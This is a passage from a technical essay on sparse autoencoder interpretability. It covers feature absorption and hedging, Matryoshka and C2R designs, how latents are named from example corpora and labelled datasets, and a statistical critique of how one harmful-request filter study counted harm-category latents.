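which falls as $\delta$ grows. The proof lets the fraud latent's direction grow longer, which would partly sidestep the penalty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, use directions of fixed length and reach the same conclusion. In the example, the factor $2 - \delta$ becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

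Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the second feature appear without the first in 5% of cases, the first feature's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 on samples with both features. A latent can therefore fire on every example of a concept and still understate the concept's strength in some of them.

### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a real model, the team used the first letter of a word as the general concept, because they could check every instance of it. "Short" is nested within "starts with S" just as fraud is nested within crime, since the word "short" always starts with S.

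The team gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then looked for the latent closest to each probe in Google's published SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

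In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually did, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

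Switching off latent 1085, the "short" latent, reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than switching off any other latent. After researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the part of that direction that the latent had absorbed.

The team also found that one SAE split words starting with L between two latents, one for lower-case "l" and one for capital "L". A classifier that used both latents did clearly better than one that used either alone, whereas adding a second latent hardly helped for the letter N.

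To measure absorption across hundreds of SAEs, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's latents. They counted a word only if one other latent partly aligned with the probe and affected the model's answer much more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of these words divided by the number that the probe correctly assigned to the letter. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the probe's direction.

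A letter's frequency is a poor predictor of its absorption rate. In a BatchTopK SAE for the same model, Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between the two across the 26 letters, which was not statistically significant. Q, J and X, all rare, had absorption rates below 10%.

### One latent for two concepts

Absorption requires a latent for each concept. If the SAE has only one latent for the concepts, minimizing reconstruction error can push it towards a blend of them. The concepts in the earlier example had overlapping directions, but co-occurrence is enough to cause blending even when the directions are perpendicular.

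Take the same 100 tokens and a single latent. If the latent points along $c$, it reconstructs the five tokens about other crimes perfectly and misses the fraud part of the sixth, for a total squared error of 1. If it tilts about 11 degrees towards $f$, the error on each of the five rises to 0.036, but the error on the fraud token falls to 0.63. The total is then 0.81. Ignoring the penalty, the best angle $\theta$ satisfies

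$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{11}}{p_{10}},$$

so the more often crime comes with fraud, the more the crime latent tilts.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, ran this experiment with one feature present in 25% of samples and another present in a fifth of those. The formula predicts that the latent will contain 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first, and the trained latent contained about a quarter as much. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent the blend, because the second feature never appeared without the first and so never made the latent fire more often. A strong enough penalty did prevent blending when the two features were only loosely correlated.

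Negative correlations between features also affect the latent. When the second feature was half as common in samples with the first feature as in those without it, the latent for the first feature included a negative component of the second. A crime latent might therefore contain some "negative cooking", because recipes rarely mention crimes.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers trained SAEs on 250 million tokens of the Pile, then added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. If an old latent had included part of a concept that now had its own latent, its direction should shift as it lost that part. The researchers compared each old latent with its counterpart in an SAE trained for just as long without the added latents. They measured the difference along the new latents' directions and subtracted the difference expected along random directions. For Gemma 2 2B, hedging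 was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but even the widest, with 65,536, had some.

In one SAE, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link to style sheets. The overall measure may be somewhat too high, because chance differences between two training runs probably also lie more along directions that are common in the data than along random ones.

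### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can also blend concepts if too few latents may fire on each token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were present on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents. The SAE learned the true features when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features, and at an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

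The pair also built an SAE from the true features and limited it to 5 active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. At that sparsity, a researcher who chose the SAE with the better reconstruction would reject the correct one. Raising a low L0 during training did not fully repair the latents, but lowering a high one to the correct value worked.

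The correct L0 depends on the training text, because some texts have more concepts per token than others. An L0 chosen for web pages may be wrong for chat logs or medical questions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the correct L0 from the average absolute cosine similarity between latents, which was lowest at the true L0 in their toy models. For Gemma 2 2B, their estimate matched the L0 at which SAEs best detected labelled concepts. They conclude that the L0 of most widely used SAEs is too low. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true features of a real model.

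### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design that discourages absorption by requiring each nested group of latents to reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose the smallest group has a latent for crime but none for fraud. If the crime latent doesn't fire on a fraud token, the group misses both the crime and fraud directions, and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires, the group misses only the fraud direction, and the error is 1. Training therefore favors a crime latent that also fires on fraud tokens.

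However, the smallest group is in effect a very narrow SAE, and hedging is worst in narrow SAEs. The group can lower its error further if its crime latent includes some of the fraud direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the fraud direction from the crime latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the researchers gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss to make the two roughly cancel.

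They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with five groups of latents, ranging in size from 128 to 32,768, and ten seeds per setting. Giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than equal weights on three measures, including splitting and the detection of labelled concepts. Higher weights did better on a test of removing unwanted correlations, and the team could not explain why. No single setting can balance the two faults for every pair of concepts, because some pairs appear together more often than others. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the design also does not ensure that the same latents recur in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

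### Consistency across samples

The ordinary sparsity penalty adds up latent strengths one token at a time. Jin and colleagues add another penalty, C2R, that looks at each latent's strengths across a whole batch. It squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. For a batch with five tokens about other crimes and one about fraud, the two solutions compare as follows:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
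|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 6 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 1.41 = 6.41 |
| Sum of batch norms | $\sqrt{6} + \sqrt{1} = 3.45$ | $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{2} = 3.65$ |

Absorption gives a lower ordinary penalty than separate latents do, but a higher sum of batch norms. C2R computes this sum for each latent and its nearest neighbour and multiplies it by the square of their cosine similarity, so latents with perpendicular directions incur no extra penalty.

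The batch norms no longer discourage absorption if one kind of crime dominates the data. With five tokens about fraud and one about another crime, the sum of the norms is 4.69 for separate latents and 4.16 for absorption, so only the factor for similar directions counteracts absorption. The team's theoretical guarantee requires a condition that depends on how balanced the data is. That condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they examined in their own SAEs.

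Jin and colleagues tested whether the training text matters by training SAEs with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, some on OpenWebText and others on the Pile. They also compared C2R with OrtSAE, which only penalizes similar directions. The table gives absorption rates on the first-letter task for each dataset, and the first column of figures shows averages over five seeds.

| SAE | OpenWebText, 500 million tokens | OpenWebText, 1 billion tokens | The Pile |
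|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.2% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 10.6% | 6.3% |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 6.6% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

The ranking was the same for both training corpora, and doubling the data did not remove absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption rates throughout. Jin and colleagues prefer C2R because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less well, but the difference is small. On a score where 1 means the model's predictions are unchanged, C2R averaged 0.963 over five seeds and Matryoshka SAEs averaged 0.960.

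Spelling is a weak test of whether the corpus matters, since "short" starts with S in every text. Fraud may appear with other crimes in court reports and with bank cards in customer-service chats, so SAEs trained on these two sources could learn different fraud latents even if their absorption rates for letters were the same. The absorption rate also depends on the model. For plain BatchTopK SAEs at layer 20, it was 14.7% in Llama 3 8B and 0.7% in Qwen3 8B.

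### Latents and human taxonomies

Even without absorption, latents may not form the hierarchies people would draw up. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested this on images, using activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and from the image input of Google's Gemma 4 E2B. For most SAE types, they treated one latent as the parent of another if it was usually active when the other was. They checked whether the child was more specific than the parent, whether a parent's children resembled one another, and whether the activation strengths of parent and child rose together.

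In an ordinary TopK SAE for CLIP, about a third of the latents already fell into sensible groups, but most of these groups had only two levels. A Matryoshka variant that nests sparsity levels instead of groups of latents had deeper hierarchies. In many SAEs, a parent latent fired more weakly when its child latent fired strongly, an effect called soft absorption. The one design with a built-in hierarchy did no better at matching meaning, because its "child" latents were rarely more specific than their parents.

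Some groups followed a human taxonomy only in part. The Matryoshka variant had a latent for chickens under "birds", with roosters, hens and eggs below it, but it also put angels under "birds", probably because of their wings. It grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under "pool". The team attributes this grouping to CLIP's training on images with captions, where these different scenes share a word.

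The results may not carry over to text. The method finds hierarchies by looking for latents that fire together, so it also misses any pair in which the child has completely absorbed the parent. The "pool" example still shows that a category can reflect the wording of the data used to train the model, even when the SAE trains only on activations from images.

### Many latents or none

A large and varied category can have many latents. Suppose the training text covers twenty kinds of fraud, each common enough to get its own latent. If the SAE has a general fraud latent and twenty specific ones, two latents fire on each mention. If each specific latent also includes the fraud direction, only one needs to fire, and the general latent is unnecessary. The SAE may then have twenty latents for fraud but none that detects fraud in general, which matters when researchers compare the number of latents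 for different harm categories.

A category that always appears with another may not get its own latent. If credit card fraud is the only fraud in the training text, every mention contains both the general fraud direction and the one specific to credit cards. A single latent along their sum reconstructs both, and neither a wider SAE nor more text of the same kind would lead training to separate them. A researcher might name this latent "fraud" and use it to look for tax fraud. But tax fraud contains only the general direction, so if the two directions are equally strong, the latent's weighted sum would be half as large as for credit card fraud, and the latent might not fire.

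Adding passages about tax fraud to the training mix would make the SAE more likely to learn a broader latent. Because of absorption, that latent might then fire on tax fraud but not on credit card fraud.

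## How labels and example sets decide what a latent is taken to mean

A trained SAE's latents have no names, so researchers name them from data. Different data can lead to different names for the same latent. The three main methods are reading the passages where a latent fires most strongly, having a language model describe such passages, and finding the label in an annotated dataset that best matches the latent's activity.

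### Strongest examples from different corpora

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explicitly includes the corpus in its definition of the first method, so a new corpus can change the passages, and therefore the latent's name, without changing the latent.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that one neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, fired most strongly on different kinds of text in different datasets. On questions from the website Quora, its strongest examples were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, they were historical events introduced by a date, and in novels they were sentences about people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

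Two people read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. Across four corpora, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions in activation space produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so finding a clear pattern for a direction is not enough to show that the model uses it.

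Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to share a topic, but the topic depends on the corpus. Similarly, the northernmost villages in Italy are German-speaking and those in Norway are fishing villages, but neither trait is what "north" means.

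SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion, because a latent is inactive on most text, whereas a neuron has a strongest example in any corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much the choice of text still matters by scoring the same latents on the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. For detection scores on Pythia 160M, reliability was 0.15 across corpora and 0.18 across random draws from one corpus. It was 0.82 when only the wording of the descriptions changed.

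The ten highest-scoring latents on the Pile and the ten highest-scoring on C4, a general collection of web pages, overlapped no more than chance would predict. A latent that scores well on code and badly on Wikipedia may simply be about code, but that can't explain the low overlap between the Pile and C4. Small samples may be part of the reason, since each had only 320,000 tokens. A latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens would have had about three examples in each.

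The newer results confirm that the text affects how well a description seems to fit, but they don't show SAE latents changing meaning as completely as the BERT neuron did. The descriptions were similar by two automatic measures under all conditions, even when the scores changed. These measures may miss differences that matter to a researcher, though.

### What automated descriptions miss

A language model that describes a latent (an "explainer") can only generalize from the evidence it is given. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the passages that activate a latent most strongly are often nearly alike, which leads the explainer to describe their shared wording. The team therefore also showed the explainer which output tokens the latent promotes and let it answer "uninterpretable".

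Descriptions can also be too broad. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), an existing description linked one latent to web development instructions, but the latent responded to the programming language Dart. Texts written to fit the old description did not activate it. Another latent was described as "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, meaning that a randomly chosen place in Italy would score higher than a randomly chosen example of something else 98.9% of the time. But its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". That could happen if the Italian passages that activated the latent most strongly in the search text were mostly lists of authors.

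Passages that do not activate a latent can help narrow its description. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure that gives the explainer ten documents that activate a latent and ten that do not. The choice of non-activating documents affects how specific the description needs to be. "Chemistry" describes the difference well if a tellurium latent's passages are compared with random web pages, but the description has to be more specific if they are compared with other chemistry papers.

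Examples that activate a latent strongly also make it look more coherent than it is. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a test of whether a passage belongs with others that activate the same latent. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest examples than for the weakest.

As with absorption, the examples that activate a latent do not show which similar texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give the example of a latent that appears to represent harmful requests but may fire on only some of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, they showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new passages also activated the latent.

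Researchers sampled 10,000 latents from a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They excluded latents that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Among those high-scoring latents, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Human readers judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. Because rarely firing latents were excluded, the results may not apply to latents for rare concepts.

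Using several explainers can expose some of these errors. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that different explainers often give contradictory descriptions of the same latent. Its software compares three explainers and three scores, then helps a person decide whether the description or the latent is at fault. The description may omit wording or context that the latent's passages share. The latent itself may be at fault if its passages have nothing in common, or if it and another latent divide a concept arbitrarily. But agreement between explainers is little evidence that the corpus was well chosen if they were all given the same passages. Three explainers given only the Quora questions would probably all have labelled the BERT neuron as being about songs.

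### Names from labelled datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that the name a neuron gets from labelled data can depend heavily on the dataset. They labelled 123 neurons in a model that recognizes 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both image collections with labelled objects. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. For example, one neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

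A neuron might respond to both objects, but the label from one dataset usually scored below the standard cut-off on the other. The team suspects differences between the datasets caused this, including how often each object appears. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

Changing the dataset also changed the directions that Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted to known concepts. Across 32 concepts, the two datasets' directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although most directions detected their concept well. The team recommends using labelled data that resembles the model's training data.

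### Fine and coarse labels

A latent's name can also depend on how detailed the labels are. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One unit fires on the dogs and the cat. In the table, precision is the share of the images the unit fires on that have the label, and recall is the share of the images with the label that the unit fires on. (The paper swaps these two names.) F1 combines the two.

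| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the dataset has no label for pets, the unit is named "dog" because that label has the highest F1 score. If the only label is "animal", that becomes its name.

The number of labels also affects how many latents a category appears to have. Suppose an SAE has fifty latents each for frauds, illnesses and dishes, and a researcher finds the best latent for each label in a dataset that has more labels for some of these subjects than for others. The subjects with more labels can then appear to have more latents, even though each has fifty.

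| Category | Latents in the SAE | Labels in the dataset | Latents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Illness | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Cooking | 50 | 1 | 1 |

Each label has one latent before the researcher groups the labels. Merging the fifty fraud labels into one category gives that category a count of fifty, although no latent has changed. A chart of these counts would make fraud look dominant, even though the SAE covers all three subjects equally.

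Coarse labels can also hide latents. For example, absorption can leave an SAE with twenty latents for kinds of fraud and none for fraud in general. If the kinds are equally common and the dataset has only the label "fraud", each latent has perfect precision but a recall of 5%, for an F1 of about 0.10. A researcher looking for a single latent that matches the label could conclude that the SAE barely represents fraud. With labels for the twenty kinds, every latent would have an F1 of 1.

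### Base rates

How common a concept is in the labelled set, known as its base rate, also affects the score. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of texts with the concept and 1% of texts without it. If the concept's base rate is $p$, the latent's precision is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)}.$$

The table applies this to 100,000 texts, using the two base rates for dogs and a much lower one.

| Base rate | Correct firings | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
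|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10,800 | 880 | 92% | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 31% | 0.46 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.02 |

The latent detects the concept equally well in all three cases, but it looks like a clean match if the label is common and noise if it is rare. A researcher who ranks latents by precision or F1 will therefore tend to favour common categories in the dataset.

AUC avoids this problem because it does not depend on the base rate, but it can fail to show that a name is too narrow. Suppose a set of 100,000 texts includes 200 about fraud, 100 of which are about credit card fraud, and a latent fires on exactly those 200. Its AUC is 1 for detecting fraud and 0.9995 for detecting credit card fraud, so the two names score almost the same. Its F1 is 1 for fraud but 0.67 for credit card fraud, which correctly favours the broader name.

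Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures for this kind of weakness. In one test, they randomly removed half of a concept's correct labels to imitate a name that is too narrow. In the other, they added as many wrong labels as correct ones to imitate a name that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, a measure based on the overlap between labels and activity, and one based on precision and recall. AUC failed one test when they used the label as the prediction, and the other when they used the unit's activity.

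Correlation also failed when the team computed it from 25 strongly activating examples and 25 random ones, a common shortcut. The name "chemistry" would fit all of a tellurium latent's strongest passages, and if the 25 random passages included no chemistry, nothing would show that the name was too broad. Van der Ben and colleagues' detection score also compares strong passages with random ones, so it may have the same weakness.

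The measures that can show a name is wrong therefore also depend on base rates. To compare F1 scores for a common and a rare concept, researchers would need to test both at the same base rate.

### Probing with scarce, unbalanced and wrong labels

Labels matter even more when researchers also use them to train a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when labels are poor, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents might need less data than one that uses the whole activation. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B, varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0% to 50%.

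For scarce and unbalanced data, the team tried several methods and kept the one that did best on validation data, as a researcher might. They compared choosing among five ordinary methods with choosing among those five plus classifiers based on 16 or 128 latents. Under normal conditions, an SAE-based classifier did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs slightly lowered average performance. Adding them didn't improve average performance with scarce or unbalanced data either.

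Wrong labels would also have distorted the choice of method, so for that test the team compared an SAE-based classifier directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The SAE-based classifier again did no better on average, and it often did worse on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts.

One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", and its test texts were French translations. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. The description was accurate for English text but left out the latent's dependence on language.

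A high score can also reflect an accidental pattern in the dataset, so naming a latent after the label it predicts can misdescribe what it detects. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, although it mainly fired on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Another latent, which fired on strings of numbers, identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78.

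Wrong labels can make a good latent look worse than it is. A latent for ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Some of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that had been labeled grammatical. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. Where they disagreed, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. The language models could be wrong too, but reading the sentences suggested that many of the original labels were mistaken.

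### Comparing latents with human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents with detailed human labels for images. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2. The labels came from two datasets, one of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and one of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

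To allow for feature splitting, the team also matched each attribute to a group of up to three latents. Their method picks the latent that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images where it fires, and looks for another latent that matches the rest. It stops if adding a latent does not improve the F1 score. These groups matched the attributes better than single latents did.

A wider SAE has more latents, so one of them is more likely to match a label by chance. Even with random weights, wider SAEs matched the labels better. The team therefore subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights from that of each trained SAE. All the trained SAEs scored well below linear probes trained separately for each attribute, so their latents captured only part of the information about these attributes in the activations.

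The researchers tested whether the matches reflected the attributes themselves by editing images to change one attribute at a time, for example giving a bird a spotted breast instead of a plain one. A correctly matched latent should switch on or off when its attribute is added or removed. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with the labels mostly improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked with far fewer latents and then fell sharply. Some latents had probably matched a label through something that often appears with the attribute, such as the background.

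Scores were higher for everyday objects than for bird attributes. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the objects being a smaller set of broader, more distinct concepts. The score therefore depends partly on the choice of labels. The researchers also acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations limit their method. The study covers only image models, so its recommendation of moderate widths may not apply to SAEs for language models.

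### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues respond to the negative probing results by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. In a probing task, the researcher already knows the concept and has labels for it, and many methods can use those labels. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, so a classifier trained on the activation has an advantage. SAEs should be more useful when the researcher is still looking for the concept, such as when trying to find which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

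An unknown concept in this sense may be a familiar one. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not have guessed that surprise in a headline predicts clicks. A linear probe for surprise could not suggest this, because someone would first have to think of labelling headlines for surprise. An SAE, by contrast, offers many candidate concepts at once. Peng and colleagues do not rule out using SAEs for known concepts, and they point to some newer positive results.

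The distinction explains why a tool can fail at probing and still be useful for exploration, but it does not make the names more reliable. Someone looking for unknown concepts has no labelled set for them and must at first rely on descriptions, which depend on the search text. This is manageable for headlines, because if a latent's description is "surprise", people can mark surprise in new headlines and check whether it predicts clicks, without using the latent again. A claim that the language model itself represents surprise needs different evidence, because surprise can be present in the headlines and predict clicks whether or not the model uses it.

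## Over-represented harm categories in safety data

Safety researchers often train SAEs on collections of harmful requests, which contain far more of some harms than others. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an SAE on such requests and linked 131 of its 134 meaningful latents to illegal and dangerous activities, but only 34 to mental health. They attribute the imbalance to their data. Their counts don't show whether the data changed the latents themselves or only the categories they seemed to belong to.

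### From 1,500 prompts to 134 latents

The pair wanted to build a filter that blocks harmful requests by checking latents that people can inspect. They later renamed the method ConceptGuard. They sampled 500 prompts each from Do-Not-Answer, AART and AdvBench, three datasets researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. They ran the prompts through Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and trained a JumpReLU SAE with 8,192 latents on activations from the attention layer of the model's first block. Training used 1.2 million tokens, but if the prompts averaged 100 tokens, they contained only 150,000, so the SAE was trained on each prompt about eight times.

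Aswal and Hudelot counted a latent as dead if its average strength was 0.005 or less, which left 473 live latents. They then used GPT-4.1 to help set aside 339 "junk" latents, which fired mainly on punctuation, common words or boilerplate. The remaining 134 were "rich" latents, which fired most strongly on tokens that seemed to carry meaning.

A cut-off based on average strength can remove latents for rare harms. A latent that fires at strength 2 on one token in a thousand averages 0.002 and counts as dead, while one that fires at 0.1 on every tenth token averages 0.01 and stays. Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that some of the discarded latents may have been useful.

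Every prompt had a label, such as "money laundering", and GPT-4.1 had grouped the labels into harm categories. A rich latent was linked to a category if at least one of the ten token positions where it fired most strongly came from a prompt in that category. The table shows the number of distinct labels in each category and the number of latents linked to it.

| Category | Labels | Linked latents |
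|---|---|---|
| Illegal and dangerous activities | 54 | 131 |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 7 | 87 |
| Privacy | 3 | 74 |
| Misinformation | 4 | 70 |
| Mental health and user safety | 2 | 34 |
| Uncategorized | 5 | 27 |
| Animal abuse | 5 | no figure |
| Sexual content | 2 | no figure |
| Graphic content | 1 | no figure |

Aswal and Hudelot attribute the 131 latents in the first category to its large number of labels. But the number of labels predicts the number of latents poorly in the other categories. Privacy has fewer labels than misinformation but more latents, and animal abuse has five labels but no latent count. The missing categories may have been merged into others, because GPT-4.1 seems to have grouped the labels more than once. Two category names differ between the published list of labels and the published latent counts.

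The links depend on prompts, so the number of labels has no direct effect on them. Fifty-four labels with one prompt each would make up less than 4% of the data.

### How many links chance would produce

Suppose that the latents had nothing to do with harm and that their strongest positions fell in random prompts. If a category holds a share $s$ of the prompts, and a latent's ten positions come from $n$ different prompts, the probability that the latent joins the category is

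$$1 - (1 - s)^n.$$

With ten different prompts, a category that makes up 32% of the data would be linked to 98% of latents (131 of 134) by chance alone. Several positions can fall in the same prompt, which lowers $n$, the number of different prompts. With five different prompts, the category would need to make up 53% of the data to be linked to as many latents. The table gives the share of the data that each category would need for chance alone to produce its count.

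| Category | Linked latents | Ten prompts | Six prompts | Five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal and dangerous activities | 131 | 31.6% | 46.9% | 53.2% |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 87 | 9.9% | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Privacy | 74 | 7.7% | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| Misinformation | 70 | 7.1% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Mental health and user safety | 34 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Uncategorized | 27 | 2.2% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
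| Total | | about 61% | about 95% | about 111% |

Five prompts per latent is too few, because the shares would add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if each prompt belongs to one category. Ten is probably too many, because it would leave 39% of the data for the three categories without a latent count, and categories that large should have had many links. With about six prompts per latent, random links could produce all six counts. This is limited evidence, because the shares can be chosen to fit the counts as long as their total is plausible.

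Aswal and Hudelot report that all 134 latents were linked to more than one category, which they take as a sign that the latents respond to several unrelated things. Random links would look much the same. With six prompts per latent and a 46.9% share for the largest category, all six would come from that category about 1% of the time, so only one or two of the 134 latents would be linked to it alone. A latent that responded only to privacy violations should have drawn all ten positions from privacy prompts, but no latent was that selective for any category.

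Some of the latents may still detect a particular harm. One published example fires on text about crime, law enforcement and avoiding capture. Another is harder to interpret, with "systems", "prices", "vulnerabilities", "animals" and "cleaning" among its strongest tokens. Counting how many of a latent's positions come from a category would give better evidence than checking whether the category appears at all. If crime made up 46.9% of the prompts, a random latent would draw four or five of ten independent positions from crime, and would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of drawing all ten. The published counts do not distinguish a latent with one crime prompt from a latent with ten.

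### Estimating the mix of prompts

Aswal and Hudelot list the labels in each category but not the number of prompts, so each category's share of the prompts has to be inferred from what is known about the three datasets.

*Do-Not-Answer* (2023) describes a set of 939 questions that a model should not simply answer. GPT-4 wrote 10 to 20 questions or question templates for each of 61 specific harms. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the number of questions in each of the dataset's five risk areas. The last column shows how many questions from each area a random sample of 500 would contain on average.

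| Risk area | Questions | Expected in a sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazards | 248 | 132 |
| Malicious uses | 243 | 129 |
| Discrimination, toxicity and hate | 176 | 94 |
| Misinformation | 155 | 83 |
| Harms from interacting with chatbots | 117 | 62 |

Do-Not-Answer is therefore not the source of the imbalance towards crime. Only part of its "malicious uses" category concerns illegal activities, and the whole category is slightly smaller than the one for information hazards, such as leaks of private data.

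AART is a more likely source. Its prompts combine sensitive topics, such as credit card fraud and kidnapping, with different text formats and regions of the world. Of the 83 labels in the study, 12 are harm types from Do-Not-Answer, and 6 match the list that Aswal and Hudelot used to label AdvBench. The other 65 must come from AART, and 50 of them are in the crime category. If AART's prompts were spread evenly over its labels, about 385 of the 500 sampled prompts would be about crime.

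If we also assume that a third of the malicious uses in Do-Not-Answer, about 43 prompts, count as crime, the category's share of all 1,500 prompts would be 29% with no AdvBench prompts in it, 45% with half of them and 62% with all of them. The share that chance would require, from 32% with ten prompts per latent to 47% with six, is within these limits, though its low end is close to the lower one.

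The estimate for privacy is tighter because the labels for AdvBench did not include privacy. About 132 prompts from Do-Not-Answer and 8 on identity theft from AART would make up 9% of the data. That is also between the table's shares for ten prompts (7.7%) and six prompts (12.5%).

These estimates do not account for filtering. Aswal and Hudelot discarded prompts that failed to draw a harmful response from the model, and they do not report how many remained in each category. If the model refused requests for hate speech more often than requests about fraud, the crime category's share would be larger than estimated.

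### More prompts, more varied prompts or a broader label

The crime category could have so many links because it had more prompts, more varied prompts, or a label that covered more subjects. The same prompts served as the SAE's training text, the search text and the labelled set, so each of these differences could have affected the results at several points.

By the frequency rule, extra crime prompts make crime concepts more likely to get their own latents. But the extra prompts also make a latent's strongest activations more likely to fall in a crime prompt, even if the latents don't change.

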